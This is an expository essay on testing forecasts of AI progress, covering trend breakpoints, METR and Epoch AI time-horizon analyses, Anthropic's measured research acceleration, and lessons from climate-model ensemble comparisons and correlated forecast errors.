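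The paper applied the same standard to claims that warming had accelerated. The years 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a heat record, but the paper concluded that this streak was not in itself evidence of acceleration.

Other climate scientists defended the word "slowdown". John Fyfe and colleagues argued in 2016 that warming had been slower in the early 2000s, and that the physical causes were worth studying. The two positions are compatible, because warming can slow for a decade for identifiable reasons while the long-term trend stays the same.

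The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose horizons double every four months, developers release a model every month, and one model happens to be one doubling above the trend. If a critic fits a new line to that model and the next six, all exactly on the old trend, the fitted doubling time is seven months. Starting one model later brings it back to four. If the odd model had been one doubling below the trend, the fitted doubling time would have been 2.8 months, an apparent acceleration.

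A trend line that starts at an unusually high point begins above where the old trend ended. Someone who claims that growth slowed at that point is therefore also claiming that the level first jumped, and has to explain both the jump and the slowdown. A permanent jump is implausible for global temperature but quite possible in AI, where a new training method can raise scores all at once.

### Curves that agree about the past

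Epoch AI looked for acceleration by comparing eight curves on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), Epoch's own mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks.

| Curve | How the score grows |
|---|---|
| Straight line | At a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Along two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest |
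| Piecewise line | At a constant rate, or at changing rates if BIC favours a break |
| Log-augmented line | At a rate that rises with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | At a rate that rises steadily |
| Power law | As a power of time greater than one |
| Exponential | At a rate that rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | Towards infinity at a finite date |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

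Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and predicted everything that came later, then added one observation and repeated the process. For METR's horizons, the first fit used data up to January 2024. The main score was the average error over the next six months, a period Epoch AI had chosen in advance. To see how robust the ranking was, Epoch AI removed single observations or short stretches of data and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

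Splitting reasoning models from the others gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML allows models only five attempts at each task and no external tools, and developers haven't focused on training for those conditions. But its data included only about a year of models from before the split, so the test could easily have missed a change.

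The reasoning split has an advantage over a breakpoint found by searching because it matches a known change in how developers train models. But Epoch AI chose the split after seeing how well reasoning models had done. It also acknowledged that, at about the same time, developers had started using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error. The evidence that progress accelerated in 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one cause. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

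The choice of models can also create a false change of trend or hide a real one. Epoch AI's default data include only models that set a new record, so more frequent releases can look like faster progress. To check for this, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with scores interpolated for every day, and the main conclusions held. Data limited to record-setting models can also hide a plateau, because a model that fails to beat the record adds no point to the chart.

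Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, seems to contradict Epoch AI. He found that a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling fit about equally well, with leave-one-out scores that differed by at most about six points. But the held-out results came from the same period as the others, so even a curve that scored clearly better might not have been the best guide to 2030.

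The forecasts differed widely. One milestone was a horizon of 125 years of human work, which Moss discussed as a possible threshold for fully automated coding.

| Curve | Average date for 125 years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The S-curve almost never reached one month. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. His estimate of that date hardly moved from his starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

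A METR researcher objected that METR had data going back to 2019, and expected most of the alternative curves to fit the early models badly. Moss added those models and found that the curves still fitted about equally well, though no smooth curve closely followed the kink that the older models put in the series. He hadn't tried a line with a breakpoint because the programs took so long to run.

I think the timing of the kink explains most of the apparent disagreement with Epoch AI. The kink falls in mid-2024, at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Moss's main data begin at roughly that point. Epoch AI's data started earlier and showed a change in 2024. Moss was mostly asking whether growth had kept accelerating since then, and had too little data to tell.

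### A faster slope or a single jump

Anthropic tests for acceleration with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic fits a line with one bend to the scores and reports the ratio of the two slopes. The ratio was 1.86 with the bend at one point and 4.28 with the bend at another.

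The choice of breakpoint can change how much a trend appears to speed up. Suppose a score rises by one point a month for 20 months and then by six points in the next two. With a breakpoint at month 20, the score rises three times as fast afterwards. With a breakpoint at month 16, it rises by ten points in the last six months, only about 1.7 times as fast as before. A single jump of four points, with growth otherwise unchanged, would have led to the same final score. In that case, the later breakpoint would still show the larger speed-up, although it rests on only two months of data.

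METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provided more data. The 1.9-fold speed-up described earlier (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) is METR's estimate for the AECI. The technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. Infobae reports that METR said its figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October.

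The interval leaves out part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses. The lowest value is below the interval's lower end of 1.5 and would mean hardly any acceleration. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

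Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule out this simpler explanation.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different groups of models and reached an intermediate view. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 had the same dates as public models, and took them to be variants of those models. If that is right, they are weaker evidence than two separately developed models would be.

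Another year of scores should help decide between these views. dprkay puts METR's recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the change. If Mythos was only a jump, the AECI should rise by about 15 points in the year after October 2026. It should rise by about 25 if dprkay is right and 29 if METR's trend continues. The 14-point gap between a single jump and METR's trend should be fairly easy to see, but the 4-point gap between dprkay's view and METR's trend may not be. Analysts also need to date all the models the same way. If they date new models from the end of training and old ones from their release, the new ones will seem to have arrived early, and progress will look faster than it was.

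The growth rate of a total can rise even if the growth rates of its parts do not. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the combined revenue growth of leading AI companies as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold, annualised, in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic's share of revenue did. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third. The trend in record scores can similarly steepen when a faster-improving developer takes the lead, so there is good reason to test each developer's trend separately.

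### Causes and missing evidence

A breakpoint dates a change but doesn't identify its cause. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and using AI in research contributed about 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, the pace would have been about 1.2 without it. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If so, the break in October 2025 is weak evidence about AI's contribution, which METR thinks grew later.

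METR had unusual access during its eleven-week investigation. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and the use of AI agents. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

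METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. METR says it could share its main conclusions freely. But much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and the METR team disagreed about parts of it.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

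That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders with only a chart, an interval and METR's judgement. The chart is evidence of a faster rise in benchmark scores. The claim about AI's share depends much more on METR's judgement, so we should be less confident in it.

METR also listed reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen further, and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical impact. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company with such a threshold may therefore have to act before the usual tests can confirm a change of trend.

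### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the newest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per month, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered an S-curve but had put the inflection point far in the future.

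The S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for the exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But these scores depend almost entirely on the newest models, which have the longest horizons. A 10% miss adds 256 to the total squared error for a model with a 160-minute horizon and 0.04 for one with a 2-minute horizon. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair and that they had tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

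Later results count heavily against this S-curve. A curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the inflection date, and METR's interval for it centres on about four hours, so the ceiling could hardly have been above eight hours. METR has since measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and the reported horizon of GPT-6 Astra on the newer task suite is about a work week, or 40 hours. That is 2.3 doublings above the ceiling, or about 2.5 standard errors even if the measurement error is as large as it was for Claude Opus 4.6.

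The paper's second model treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. Growth can then continue after one ability levels off, because the other is still rising. Ge and colleagues proved for a simplified version that a series of technologies that each follow an S-curve can produce long, nearly exponential growth. Once the last one passes its inflection point, the total is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so at most two doublings remain.

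Their fit put the inflection point for basic training in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The projection stayed close to METR's old exponential, which doubled every seven months, until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Actual horizons grew much faster than that before July 2026, so the fitted constants were wrong and the old exponential was too slow.

The idea behind the model could still be right if the inflection point comes later. With a trend of 3.6-month doublings and an error like GPT-5's, a complete halt in progress would show up in about four months. But an S-curve at its inflection point still grows at half its early rate, so by the same calculation it would take more than seven months to distinguish from an unchanged trend. If reasoning passed its inflection point in June 2026, METR's data might not show it clearly until early 2027.

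The model is also hard to refute, because Ge and colleagues expect a plateau only if there is no new breakthrough. If progress continues, the model's defenders can say that there was one. To make the forecast testable, they would have to say beforehand what would count as a breakthrough. Ge and colleagues' more modest claim, that exponential forecasts are fragile, has held up better. Moss independently found that a curve with a ceiling fitted the data about as well as the others did.

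The slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks, which Naam cites, could also be a sign of a slowdown. But he chose the four months from June to October 2026 after seeing the data, so the finding needs support from later months.

*METR Time Horizons*, written when METR changed its suite in January, gives a reason to expect a slowdown that doesn't depend on which curve we fit. It argues that horizons have grown faster than before because developers have been moving compute into RL. A developer that raises RL's share of compute from 1% to 50% multiplies its RL compute by fifty, on top of any growth in total compute, but can't do this again. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the total. The post predicted that horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown yet, but the prediction also covers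 2027.

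## Comparing an observation with an ensemble of models

An ensemble is a set of models, curves or forecasters whose outputs we read together as one forecast. These outputs nearly always differ, so an observation that matches some of them will contradict others. Whether the ensemble as a whole has failed depends on what the differences represent.

### Two readings of an ensemble

We can read an ensemble of models as repeated estimates of one true value or as a sample of possible outcomes. On the first reading, the models are like twenty people measuring the same table, whose average will probably be very close to its true length. On the second, they are like twenty throws of a die. The average will be close to 3.5, but the next throw may well be a 1 or a 6.

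In the truth-centred reading, the members are like the measurements of the table. Each equals the truth plus an error, and the errors average zero. *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2018) calls this the "perfect ensemble assumption" and acknowledges that it may be optimistic. The paper treats climate models as a sample from an infinite population of possible models, whose mean is the true future climate. If the sample has n independent members with a standard deviation of s, the variance of its mean is s²/n, so with enough members the mean would almost exactly equal the truth.

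In the exchangeable reading, the members and the truth are all draws from the same distribution. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson, 2015) calls this "statistical consistency", meaning that the observation is statistically indistinguishable from the members, so each member is an equally likely scenario. Adding members improves our estimate of the distribution's centre and width, but it doesn't bring the truth closer to the centre.

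### One observation and two verdicts

Suppose twenty forecasts of annual growth in the ECI average 15 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The observed growth is 9 points, with a standard error of 1. Each reading leads to its own test of the 6-point gap:

standard-error test (truth-centred): z = 6 / √(4²/20 + 1²) ≈ 4.5

spread test (exchangeable): z = 6 / √(4² + 4²/20 + 1²) ≈ 1.4

If the errors follow a bell curve, a sound ensemble would produce a z of 4.5 or more, in either direction, less than once in 100,000 times, and a z of 1.4 or more about 16% of the time. The standard-error test therefore rejects the ensemble and the spread test doesn't, although both use the same data. The spread test has one extra term, 4², which allows for the distance between the truth and the centre of the distribution. The extra 1 in the formula for a prediction interval likewise allows for a new model's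 distance from a trend line.

If the exchangeable reading is right, the standard-error test will often reject a perfect ensemble. The truth typically lies about 4 points from the centre, however many forecasts there are. But the test assumes that the truth is at the centre, and that the ensemble's mean differs from it by only about 0.9 points with 20 forecasts and 0.09 with 2,000. With a measurement error of 1 point, the test would reject a perfect ensemble 53% of the time with 20 forecasts and 62% with 200. If we could measure growth exactly, the rate would approach 100% as the ensemble grew.

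If the truth-centred reading is right, the spread test is too lenient. The observation should fall within about 2.6 points of the ensemble's mean 95% of the time, but the test wouldn't reject the ensemble until the gap passed 8.3 points.

Past results can help us choose between the readings. With twenty members, a typical member's errors should be about 4.5 times as large as the mean's under the truth-centred reading, but only about 1.4 times as large under the exchangeable reading. If averaging has improved past forecasts only a little, we should use the spread test.

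### Climate models and the tropical atmosphere

Climate scientists argued over the standard-error test when they compared models with observations of the tropical troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere in the tropics. Models predict that greenhouse gases warm this layer more than the surface below, but some satellite and weather-balloon records since 1979 showed little or no warming there. In 2007, Douglass, Christy, Pearson and Singer concluded that the disagreement between the models and the observations was statistically significant. The next year, Singer claimed that their findings falsified the hypothesis of human-caused greenhouse warming.

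Santer, Thorne and colleagues (2008), in *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere*, found two errors in the test. Douglass and his co-authors had divided the gap between the models' average trend and the observed trend by s/√n, the standard error of the average. They had also treated the observed trend as exact.

Nineteen models gave an average trend of 0.215 °C per decade for the lower troposphere from 1979 to 1999. The standard deviation between models was 0.092, so the standard error of the average was only 0.021. The table compares this average with two satellite records, one from the company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) and one from the University of Alabama at Huntsville (UAH).

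| Record | Observed trend (°C per decade) | Range of ±2 standard errors | Douglass test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0.166 | −0.10 to 0.43 | 2.25 | 0.37 |
| UAH | 0.060 | −0.22 to 0.34 | 7.16 | 1.11 |

Values beyond about 2 are significant, so the original test rejects the models with both records. The corrected test adds the variance of the observed trend and does not reject the models with either record.

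The observed trend is uncertain mainly because of El Niño and its cooling opposite, La Niña. If El Niños happen to fall early in the period and a La Niña falls at the end, the trend is lower. Santer and colleagues illustrated this with five runs of one Japanese model. The runs had the same physics and greenhouse gases but different starting conditions, and their trends ranged from 0.042 to 0.371 °C per decade.

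Because a warm month usually follows another warm month, 252 monthly temperatures also carry much less information than 252 independent ones. Santer and colleagues calculated an effective sample size:

n_e = n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between one month's departure from the trend line and the next month's. For the RSS record r is 0.884, so n_e is about 16. This makes the trend's standard error more than four times as large as it would be if the months were independent.

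They then tried the tests on artificial temperature series generated by the same random process. One series served as the observation and the rest as the models, so a 5% test should have rejected about 5% of the time. The Douglass test rejected 65% of the time with 19 series and 84% with 100. Theory predicts the same rates. If the observation is exchangeable with n ensemble members, the test statistic has a standard deviation of √(n + 1) instead of 1. Its absolute value therefore exceeds 1.96 about 65% of the time with 18 members and 84% with 99.

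The corrected test's rejection rates came within one or two percentage points of the intended rates. But like the standard-error test in the ECI example, it still divides the models' variance by the number of models. It worked on the artificial series because they differed only by random noise, which the observation's standard error already allowed for. If the models' underlying trends also differ, and the true trend is like another draw from the same distribution, the corrected test will also reject too often. Santer and colleagues therefore compared the observed trend with each of 49 individual model runs. At the 5% level, none of the runs differed significantly from the RSS trend and one differed from the UAH trend.

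A stricter test used the difference between surface and tropospheric warming. El Niño warms both, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the shared noise and makes smaller model errors detectable. The corrected test still found no significant discrepancy with RSS data, but it rejected the models for all four surface records when UAH data was used, with test statistics between 2.7 and 3.5. Santer and colleagues trusted the RSS record more, partly because it agreed better with newer balloon data and with basic theory, but they acknowledged that they hadn't settled which record was more accurate. The models' agreement with observations still depended on that question, even though the Douglass test was invalid.

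### A discrepancy that a better test found

In 2013 John Fyfe, Nathan Gillett and Francis Zwiers compared climate models with the slowdown in global surface warming. According to a summary by PCIC, a Canadian climate research centre that Zwiers directed, they found that observed warming was significantly less than the models had simulated for both 1993–2012 and 1998–2012. The same models reproduced the rate of warming from 1900 to 2012.

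Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers (2014), in *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years*, used a test that didn't depend on one reading of the ensemble. Slides by Fyfe, in *The Global Warming Hiatus*, give two versions of its assumptions. One treats models and observations as interchangeable (the exchangeable reading), while the other treats only the models as interchangeable with each other. Natural variability could have explained the gap between simulated and observed warming if it had happened to cool the real world more than the simulated ones, but Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers report that their tests gave this a low probability. Lin (2016) adds that the observed trends generally fell below the 5th percentile of the simulations, so comparison with individual runs also pointed to a discrepancy.

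The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) made a similar comparison for 1998–2012, setting 114 model runs against 100 versions of the observed temperature record (*Box TS.3, Figure 1*). The versions differ only in how researchers construct the global average. Only the spread of the model runs represents natural variability, so the comparison doesn't count it twice. In 111 of the 114 runs, the warming trend was higher than in every version of the record. If the observation were exchangeable with the runs, it would have about a 3.5% chance (4 in 115) of ranking among the lowest four. The result was less surprising than that, because people had picked the period after noticing that warming was slow.

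*Reconciling controversies about the 'global warming hiatus'* (Medhaug, Stolpe and colleagues, 2017) traced the conflicting conclusions to different definitions of the hiatus and different datasets. Medhaug and colleagues reconciled models and data by combining the effects of changes in the forces acting on the climate, ocean heat uptake, natural variability and gaps in the observations. A later paper by Stolpe and colleagues describes some of the measurement problems. The records underrepresented the regions that were warming fastest, and changes of instrument had biased the sea temperature measurements. Researchers had also compared sea surface temperatures with the temperatures of the air above, as if both warmed at the same rate.

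Lewandowsky, Cowtan and colleagues (2018), in *The ‘pause’ in global warming in historical context*, were more critical of the original claims. They collected 50 papers on the divergence, covering periods that averaged 14.6 years, and repeated the comparisons with the data available at the time. They found statistical evidence of a divergence only from 2011 to 2013, and that evidence depended on questionable statistical choices. Revisions to the data also mattered. A new version of the British temperature record, released in 2012, changed the trend since 1998 from slightly negative to positive.

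They also objected to comparing observations with the average of all the models. Averaging cancels the natural variability in each run, but the real climate is a single run that keeps its variability. When other researchers selected the runs in which El Niño was in the observed phase, the gap between models and observations shrank considerably or disappeared. The few runs that reproduced the slowdown also warmed as much as the rest by the end of the century, so matching the slowdown was no reason to expect less warming later.

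Fyfe et al. used a much better test than Douglass et al., but a statistically significant result still couldn't show why the models and observations differed. Other researchers' explanations mostly involved chance, the models' inputs and the measurements, and didn't require the models to overestimate the climate's response to greenhouse gases.

### Rank histograms

The percentile check on a forecaster's calibration also works for an ensemble that has made many forecasts, if we rank each outcome among the members. With four members there are five possible ranks, from below all of them to above all of them. In the exchangeable reading, each rank has a probability of one fifth, so about ten of 50 outcomes should fall in each rank. A chart of these counts is called a rank histogram. The counts below are invented.

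| Shape | Outcomes at each rank, lowest to highest | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 11, 9, 10, 8, 12 | The spread is about right |
| U-shaped | 19, 6, 4, 5, 16 | The members are too close together |
| Dome-shaped | 3, 11, 20, 12, 4 | The members are too far apart |
| Sloping upward | 3, 6, 9, 14, 18 | The forecasts are too low |

To test whether the counts are more uneven than chance alone would explain, we can square each count's difference from ten, add the squares and divide by ten. If the outcomes are independent, a result above 9.5 is significant at the 5% level. The flat example gives 1.0, and the other three give between 14 and 20.

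We can also use the histogram to choose between the two readings. If the members scatter independently around the truth, each has an even chance of being above or below it, so the truth will usually rank near the middle and the histogram will be dome-shaped. With twenty members, between 6 and 14 of them would fall below the truth 96% of the time, compared with 43% in the exchangeable reading. In the ECI example, only one or two of the twenty forecasts would typically be below 9. A count that low is quite possible if the truth is exchangeable with the forecasts, but nearly impossible if they scatter independently around it.

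Measurement error can produce a U-shaped rank histogram even if the ensemble is sound. Suppose forecasts of a time horizon have the right spread, half a doubling, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.93 doublings, as METR's did for Claude Opus 4.6. About 54% of the measured horizons would fall outside the middle 80% of the forecasts, instead of 20%. The usual remedy is to add random errors of the same size to the ensemble members before ranking the outcome among them.

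An ensemble's score also depends on its size. A common way to score an ensemble is to fit a bell curve to its members and take the logarithmic score, which Siegert and colleagues call the Ignorance score. They showed that small ensembles score worse even if their members come from exactly the right distribution, because a few members give poor estimates of its mean and spread. With five members, the average penalty is more than 0.5, or a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 per outcome. In a test on European summer temperatures, the uncorrected score favoured large ensembles drawn from past climate over smaller ones from a physical model, and their corrected score reversed the order. Someone who compares five models of AI progress with a survey of 500 people should make a similar correction, although their formula assumes independent members and a bell curve.

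### Ensembles of AI forecasts

Annual forecasts of AI progress produce one rank a year. A sound ensemble has a one-in-eight chance that the first four outcomes will all fall on the same side of its median, so four outcomes above the median would not clearly show bias. Using several benchmarks gives more ranks, but one strong model can raise the scores on all of them at once, so the ranks won't be independent. Testing the difference between scores on two benchmarks would remove some of this shared movement, as subtracting surface warming did for the climate models.

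Nobody can rerun the history of AI to see how much growth would have varied by chance. The standard error of 1 point in the ECI example measures only how precisely we know the growth that happened, not how different it might have been if researchers had discovered how to train reasoning models a year later. If such luck has a standard deviation of 3 points a year, even the standard-error test gives a z of only 1.8 and no longer rejects the ensemble. We could estimate this variation with a simulation like the AI Futures Model, but the estimate would depend on the simulation's assumptions.

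An ensemble of AI forecasts is often a collection of what people happen to have published. Someone who expects nothing unusual has little reason to write a forecast, and many who do write one extend the same charts, so their errors are probably correlated. If the collection grows from 20 similar forecasts to 80, the standard error of its mean halves, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. The spread of the forecasts is a safer guide than the standard error, but it can be too narrow if everyone relies on the same data, or too wide if extreme forecasts attract more attention. If the outcome falls outside the range of 20 central estimates, we can't conclude that it had only a 2-in-21 chance of doing so, as we could if it were exchangeable with the forecasts.

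A published central estimate is more like the average of many climate runs than a single run, because the forecaster has already averaged over good and bad luck. To compare such estimates with an outcome, we should add back the uncertainty each forecaster stated. If each of the twenty ECI forecasters gave a standard deviation of 3 points, combining it with the 4-point spread between forecasters gives a total of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, and the z for the observed growth of 9 falls from 1.4 to 1.2.

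We can also test each forecaster separately, as Santer and colleagues did with individual runs. If a forecaster states a standard deviation of 3 and the measurement error is 1, observed growth of 9 points is significantly below any central estimate above 15.2. Nearly half of the forecasters would fail this test even though the ensemble passes easily, so someone who had predicted 20 points couldn't defend that forecast by citing the ensemble's success.

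## Ensemble members that share errors

If twenty forecasts extend the same METR chart, any mistake in the chart affects all of them. Averaging the forecasts can't remove the mistake, and comparing them can't reveal it. This problem is worse when the forecasts' errors are more strongly correlated.

### The effective number

Suppose an ensemble has n members. Each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Dividing by n² gives

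variance of the mean error = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With independent members, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. The effective number is how many independent members would give the same variance as the correlated ones. Setting σ²/n_eff equal to the expression above gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 members and r = 0.8, the effective number is 20/16.2, or about 1.2. Five members would give nearly the same number, and a thousand would give only 1.25, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall quickly.

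The correlation has to be measured for the quantity under test. *Wave Extremes in the North East Atlantic from Ensemble Forecasts* (Breivik, Aarnes and colleagues, 2013) studied ten-day-ahead forecasts from a weather ensemble with 51 members. The members' wave heights had a correlation of about 0.20, so the 51 members count as fewer than five independent members. For the highest waves, which were the study's focus, the correlation was only about 0.05, and the same formula gives almost 15.

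### An error that the spread doesn't show

The effective number accounts for only one of the two effects of shared errors. If every pair of errors has correlation r, we can split each member's error into a part that all members share, with variance rσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − r)σ². The members differ from each other only in their individual parts. If s is the standard deviation we see among the forecasts, then s² is about (1 − r)σ², and

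standard deviation of the shared error = s × √(r / (1 − r))

In the earlier ECI example, twenty forecasts of annual growth average 15 points with a standard deviation of 4, and the observed growth is 9 points with a standard error of 1. If r is 0.8, then σ² is 16/0.2 = 80. The shared error has a variance of 64 and a standard deviation of 8, twice the spread we can see. The test becomes

z = 6 / √(8² + 4²/20 + 1²) ≈ 0.7

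Using the effective number of 1.2 in the standard-error test, but keeping the visible standard deviation of 4, gives a z of 1.6. This is still more than twice the correct value, because the visible standard deviation leaves out most of each member's error.

The table shows how the verdict on the same 6-point miss depends on r.

| Correlation of errors | Effective number of 20 members | Standard deviation of the shared error | z |
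|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 12 | 0.5 |

The first and third rows repeat the results of the standard-error test and the test against the ensemble's spread. The truth-centred reading assumes that r is 0. The exchangeable reading implies that r is 0.5, because the truth is then as far from the centre as a typical member is, and every member's error includes that distance. The right value of r may be neither of these. In this example the ensemble fails at the 5% level if r is below about 0.32 and passes if it is higher.

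Shared error also includes the luck of when discoveries happen, which affects every forecast, so a high r does not prove that forecasters copied each other.

### Agreement and joint misses

If the errors were independent, the true growth would lie between about 13 and 17 points with 95% probability. With r = 0.8 the range is −1 to 31, so agreement among the twenty forecasters is very weak evidence about growth. In a research brief, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes likewise says that whether agreement among climate models is a sign of robustness depends on how independent the models are.

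When forecasters share errors, many of them missing together is little more evidence against them than a single miss. Suppose twenty well-calibrated forecasters each give an 80% interval. If their errors are independent, the chance that more than half of the intervals miss is about 0.06%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, that chance rises to about 15%, not far below the 20% chance that any single interval misses.

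The spread can also shrink without any gain in accuracy. Suppose r is 0.5 in the ECI example, and each forecaster then reads the others' forecasts and moves halfway towards the average. The average stays at 15, so the ensemble still misses by 6 points. But the visible standard deviation falls from 4 to 2, and the z from the test against the spread rises from 1.4 to 2.6. The test now rejects an ensemble that it accepted before. The standard deviation of the shared error is still 4, but r has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. So it is safer to estimate the size of the shared error directly than to reuse a value of r from an ensemble with a different spread.

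### Can any ensemble escape refutation this way?

Defenders of an ensemble can excuse any miss by claiming afterward that its members' errors were highly correlated, unless the estimate of the shared error comes from past forecasts and is fixed before the outcome is known.

Suppose the same group's average forecast missed by 9, 6, 10 and 6 points in four earlier years, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The mean squared miss is about 63. Subtracting 1 for measurement error and 0.8 for the individual errors that remain in the average leaves about 61, so the shared error has a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. Four misses give only a rough estimate, with a 95% range from about 5 to 23 points. But any value in that range is large enough for the ensemble to pass after a 6-point miss, so even a short record can be enough to decide some cases. If all the past misses had been in the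 same direction, the forecasters should have corrected the next forecast for this bias instead of widening it.

An ensemble with a shared error of 8 points fails only if growth is below about −1 or above 31 points. Forecasters who defend their forecast by citing this error must accept that it covered everything from no progress to twice the expected rate. The wide range also counts against them when their forecast is compared with a rival's. For example, a forecast of 11 points with a standard deviation of 4 would have given the outcome of 9 about 2.4 times as much probability density as the ensemble did.

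If the forecasters published a narrow range based on the visible spread, their forecast must be judged by that range. Suppose growth turned out to be 29 points. Testing against the spread gives a z of 3.3 and rejects the forecast. Including a shared error of 8 points would lower the z to 1.7, but the forecasters didn't publish that wider range.

Many ensembles of AI forecasts have no past record. For these, a critic can at best report the value of r at which the verdict changes, such as 0.32 in the ECI example, and argue about whether the true value is likely to be higher. Measurements from other ensembles can serve as evidence.

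### Dependence among language models

Researchers have measured shared errors in panels of language models that act as judges, where each model picks an answer and the panel takes the majority's answer. These panels are useful for this because people have already labelled the correct answers, so researchers can identify every error.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When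 all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges.

Kohli found that differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Such differences would make even unrelated judges fail together on the harder items.

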